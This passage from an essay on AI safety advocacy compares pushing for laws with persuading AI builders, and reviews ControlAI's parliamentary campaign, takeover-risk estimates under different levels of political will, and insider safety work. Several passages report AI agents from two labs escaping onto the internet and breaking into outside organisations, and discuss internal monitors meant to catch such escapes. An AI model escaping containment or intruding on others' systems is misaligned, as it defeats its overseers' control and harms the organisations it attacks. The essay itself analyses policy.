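The group should also count only the difference its campaign makes. The law's other three factors multiply to 0.4, so a campaign that raises its chance of passing from 8 to 10 percent adds 0.008 to the product. The builder route's other factors multiply to 0.1, so a campaign that raises the companies' chance of agreeing from 45 to 50 percent adds only 0.005.

The comparison changes more for a weakest-builder risk, where the danger depends entirely on the least careful builder. A voluntary scheme that covers 40 percent of builders almost certainly leaves that one out, so its effect falls towards zero. The law covers every builder, and its effect stays at 0.04 if compliance of 0.8 means that each builder does four-fifths of what the law requires. If it means that one builder in five ignores the law, the least careful builder is probably among them, and the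 law also achieves almost nothing. For this kind of harm, enforcement against the last holdout matters more than average compliance.

Risk reduction is the least certain factor. Advocates can count the builders a law covers, auditors can check compliance, and past bills give a rough idea of the chance of passing. But nobody has seen outside testing prevent a catastrophe, so the invented 0.5 could just as well be 0.05. If both routes would produce the same test, this factor cancels out of the comparison between them, but it still affects whether the campaign is worth running.

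### Three aims

The best route also depends on what the group is asking for.

| | Publishing a safety framework | Outside testing before release | A worldwide halt to building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builders who must act** | Five to twenty frontier developers | The same ones, including the least careful | Anyone who could build it, now or later |
| **Cost to them** | Some staff time | Delay to each model, some secrecy | The product they most want to build |
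| **Verification** | Anyone can look at a website | Easy to confirm access, hard to judge the tests | Hard, though large data centres are visible |
| **Time available** | No need to wait | Before each major release | Unknown, possibly a few years |
| **Need for other countries** | Little | Some | Essential, above all the United States and China |
| **Route that fits** | Builders first, then law for the stragglers | Builders to develop the tests, law to require them | Law, through a treaty |

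Advocates have mostly succeeded in getting AI companies to publish safety frameworks, because each company could do so with little effort and without waiting for the others. The remaining aim is to improve the frameworks' contents. A safety team can replace a vague paragraph with a better one from a rival's framework within a month, which is faster than legislation. Law is more useful for setting minimum requirements that the least interested companies would otherwise skip.

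Outside testing costs enough that a careful company can lose customers to a careless one, and rivals who agree to wait for each other's tests risk an antitrust lawsuit. A statute solves both problems, but legislators need to know how many days testers require, what access they need and who should pay them. They can learn this first from voluntary testing, which can also expose dangers in the testing itself. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic's models got onto the internet and broke into three organisations partly because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other.

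A worldwide halt needs law because a company that stops its own work can't make others do the same, which is the core of Yudkowsky's argument. Even a national ban would be mainly a step towards a treaty. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, would ban any AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so in practice the ban would depend on the bill's powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system.

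### The case for lawmakers and the public

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. He estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought this was backwards. In his view, the main problem was incentives, which more research wouldn't fix. An executive who releases a model early gets much of the profit and credit, while strangers bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. He wanted developers to have to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. His group drafted legislation and talked to congressional staff so that a bill would be ready when a crisis came.

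Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, wants a global halt to frontier development until it is safe to continue. She argued in 2023 that advocates should make companies prove their products are safe, rather than take on the burden of proving them dangerous. She also preferred "pause" to "regulate AI" as a message because it was hard to misunderstand. And she thought public pressure would help people working inside institutions, since a company would have more reason to let evaluators in if it feared the public.

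According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Elmore has said that her group's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The article also quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, who feared that allying with broader anti-AI groups would fill the movement with passionate people who misunderstood the problem. He gave the water use of data centres as an example.

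*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues for quieter persuasion. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials, and believes that a majority of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay describes four levels: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when doing so is politically damaging. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but the author could count only about three at the fourth level.

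These estimates are rough, and the author tells readers to discount his argument because his think tank does this kind of work. The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". But a commenter found that about 7 percent of the submissions used other words to raise concerns about loss of control.

The essay argues that a single meeting is unlikely to achieve much, and that policymakers need to hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. One organisation, however, reports much better results from a single meeting.

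### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI asks lawmakers for a meeting, tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to say so publicly. ControlAI (2026) describes how informed lawmakers would form a coalition of countries that treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. Those countries would then pass national bans and sign international agreements, which they could enforce with inspections and sanctions.

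| Stated result | Figure | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of its British statement | 125 by 5 May 2026 | Well, because supporters sign publicly |
| Lawmakers briefed in all countries | 279 by March 2026 | Poorly, because MPs don't have to disclose meetings |
| British lawmakers who sign after a briefing | About half | Only from ControlAI's records |
| Action in the British Parliament | Two debates, an amendment and a bill | Well, because Parliament publishes them |
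| Messages sent to elected officials, on its US page | More than 195,000 | Poorly, and the number doesn't show their effect |

A rate of one in two looks surprising next to the canvassing study. This is probably partly because lawmakers who accept a meeting are already curious, and signing is much easier than changing one's priorities. The British statement also asks for less than ControlAI ultimately wants. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but doesn't mention a ban. In September, a little over 70 MPs and peers signed a request for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

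*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and began without contacts there. It gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year. That is roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that had gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. The evaluators concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics.

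Both evaluators disclose that they belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Their comparison also looks less impressive if only MPs are counted. ControlAI has 93 supporters at Westminster, only about half of whom are MPs, and another 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, though it began with a popular cause and famous supporters. Friends of the Earth, with a far larger staff, got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change, and Parliament passed a climate law three and a half years after that campaign started.

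ControlAI has no such law yet. In March 2026, 11 MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch" and also opposed Sobel's bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. However, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

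In Britain, ControlAI's campaign seems weakest with ministers. The comparison by lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Many of those meetings were ordinary government business, but ControlAI's next hundred signatures may matter less than a few conversations with the people who control Parliament's timetable.

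### Ten people inside a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, assumes that advocates may not succeed in time. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company that talks about AI risk but does little to stop its systems from pursuing their own goals. Ten employees take the danger seriously, and they can gather evidence of the risk, add safeguards, and do research to make the next model more trustworthy.

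These employees have little influence, so they must make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safeguards have to use few resources and must not slow down anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with 3 percent of the company's computing power. He thinks researchers elsewhere should develop methods for them that fit these limits, and that every major developer should have at least some employees like this. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff.

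Commenters on his essay doubted that ten people could do so much. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that made nobody's work harder, and put the likely share of computing power closer to 0.3 percent. This commenter did accept that it was feasible to review what the company's own AI systems had done internally, after the fact. Others pointed out that a company could keep information from the group or stop hiring people like them.

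Internal monitoring would have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026. The company has many more than ten safety staff, yet it learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. The attack supports Shlegeris's view that cheap internal monitoring is valuable, but it also suggests that having worried employees doesn't guarantee a working monitor.

Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) lists four kinds of useful work, much of which companies can start now: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. He acknowledged that the last was highly controversial and that many of his readers assumed it did more harm than good. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, so he has a personal stake in the case for such projects. Information security is easier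 to defend, because protecting a model from thieves helps even if one thinks the company shouldn't have built it. It was also the area where AI companies had published the least evidence of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House.

People who work inside companies or governments struggle to show that they made a difference. If a monitor stops an AI agent from escaping, there is no incident to investigate. An official who adds a clause that an adviser suggested may have already planned to include it, and the adviser often can't name the official. Secrecy can also hide bad work, since an adviser who gives a minister poor advice rarely faces public criticism. Funders could ask insiders to record in advance what they expect to change, then pay a trusted outsider to interview the people they advised. This wouldn't settle who deserved the credit, but it would give funders better evidence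 than a list of meetings.

### How much political will there is

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks that which work is useful depends on how much political will there is. His plans run from D, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to add safeguards, to A, in which countries enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. Plans B and C are for levels of political will in between. An advocate should help the ten insiders under Plan D, while under Plan A it makes sense to work on inspections and on research that takes years.

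Greenblatt first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, as *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent. On the newer estimates, an advocate who raises the chance of reaching Plan A by one percentage point reduces the risk by

> 0.01 × (45 – 19) = 0.26 percentage points

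Insiders who cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44.7 percent would achieve about the same. Both seem like plausible lifetime achievements for a small group, so the numbers don't strongly favour either kind of work. They are also one person's judgement. Greenblatt came second among 413 people in a 2025 contest to forecast AI, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but nobody has a track record of predicting takeovers under hypothetical treaties.

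Advocates can change the amount of political will, and the CeSIA essay criticises Greenblatt's framework for treating it as fixed. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt and others published in July 2026, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. If nobody works on political will until then, the agreement is unlikely to be ready.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, wrote for a time when political will was low. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance had said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggested three things to do:

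- Make better arguments, to officials or to the public, so that governments care more.
- Propose policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals governments already have. Her examples include defensive technologies of the kind d/acc promotes, stronger government monitoring of AI, and preparation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Draft proposals that governments won't accept yet, and keep them ready for an incident that changes their minds.

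She insisted that the other goals be genuine, because she considers integrity vital in policy advocacy. She also thought no single organisation could do all three things well. A group of lawyers can keep a bill up to date for years at little cost, while public campaigners need attention now. But drafting ahead carries a financial risk, as Green-Lowe's group found when it closed before the crisis it had prepared for.

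### Access and criticism

A group that depends on access may stop saying what it thinks. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, but the final text didn't name any specific risk because its drafters worried that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with one. CeSIA considered the text for two weeks, refused to sign, and sent its own version. CeSIA had made a similar compromise by removing the page about risks from its website, which the author now considers a mistake.

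Access to companies can come with similar conditions. METR, for example, could investigate the July attack only by agreeing not to assess OpenAI's response. The public still learned a great deal it wouldn't have known otherwise, so the agreement was probably worth it.

Public criticism also has drawbacks. The CeSIA essay says that organisations known purely for advocacy can gain only limited influence in international institutions. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting with a legislator's office can make it harder for other groups to get meetings there.

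Separate organisations can avoid some of these problems by specialising. Campaigners who need nothing from a company can criticise it, and evaluators can work inside it without joining protests. The two can still damage each other, because an official may not distinguish between them, and experiments have found that moderates benefit only slightly when radicals are active in the same movement. Groups that want both access and the freedom to speak publicly should settle the terms before accepting access. An evaluator could insist on publishing its findings without the company's approval, and a policy group could keep its view of the risks on its website whatever it says in meetings.

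### Predictions that 2026 tested

Some people on each side say that the other route has already failed. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners shouldn't trust industry, and that all frontier developers were in the same "race to the bottom". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, dismissed the companies' calls for a slower pace in September. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat".

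The events of 2026 only partly support critics of voluntary promises. As they expected, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. But Anthropic and OpenAI later paused some of their most valuable work and let outside evaluators in, though no law required either. Elmore's 2023 prediction that pressure would make companies welcome evaluators was quite accurate, although the attack on Hugging Face probably influenced the companies more than any protest did. The pauses were too short to show whether companies would ever wait long enough to matter for superintelligence.

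The claim that governments won't act has held up less well. It looked reasonable in 2025, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and the EU was preparing to delay parts of its AI Act. By December 2026, three American states had frontier safety laws and the European Commission had begun using its powers over developers. Vance hadn't wanted to discuss safety in Paris, but Miotti reports that he later told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The November elections also brought in a Congress more open to regulation. Still, neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a frontier safety law, so people who expected national governments to move slowly have been right so far.

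Two predictions by supporters of the law route have held up poorly. ControlAI wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn its momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change", but the government has rejected its main proposals. The CeSIA essay, published shortly before the July attack became public, predicted that probably no warning would be convincing enough in time. Within two months of the attack, a British MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and two American legislators had announced one. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found that members of both parties were proposing responses. The essay's narrower claim that officials tend to learn only about cyberattacks from such events has held up better, since Congress does seem to be concentrating on cybersecurity.

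On the builder side, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations, which weakens the idea that careful companies would at least keep their own systems contained. The fear that public campaigning would make companies shut evaluators out also looks weaker, because companies offered more access in the same months that campaigners, employees and legislators were criticising them most. The worry about mixing AI safety with other complaints has had more support, since voters in November mostly used their local ballots to oppose data centres.

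Whittlestone's forecast was among the more accurate. She wrote in 2025 that a high-profile AI failure might revive political interest, perhaps within months, and that advocates should have proposals ready. It took longer than she suggested, but when it came, ControlAI already had a draft ban to give to Sobel, who introduced it less than two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
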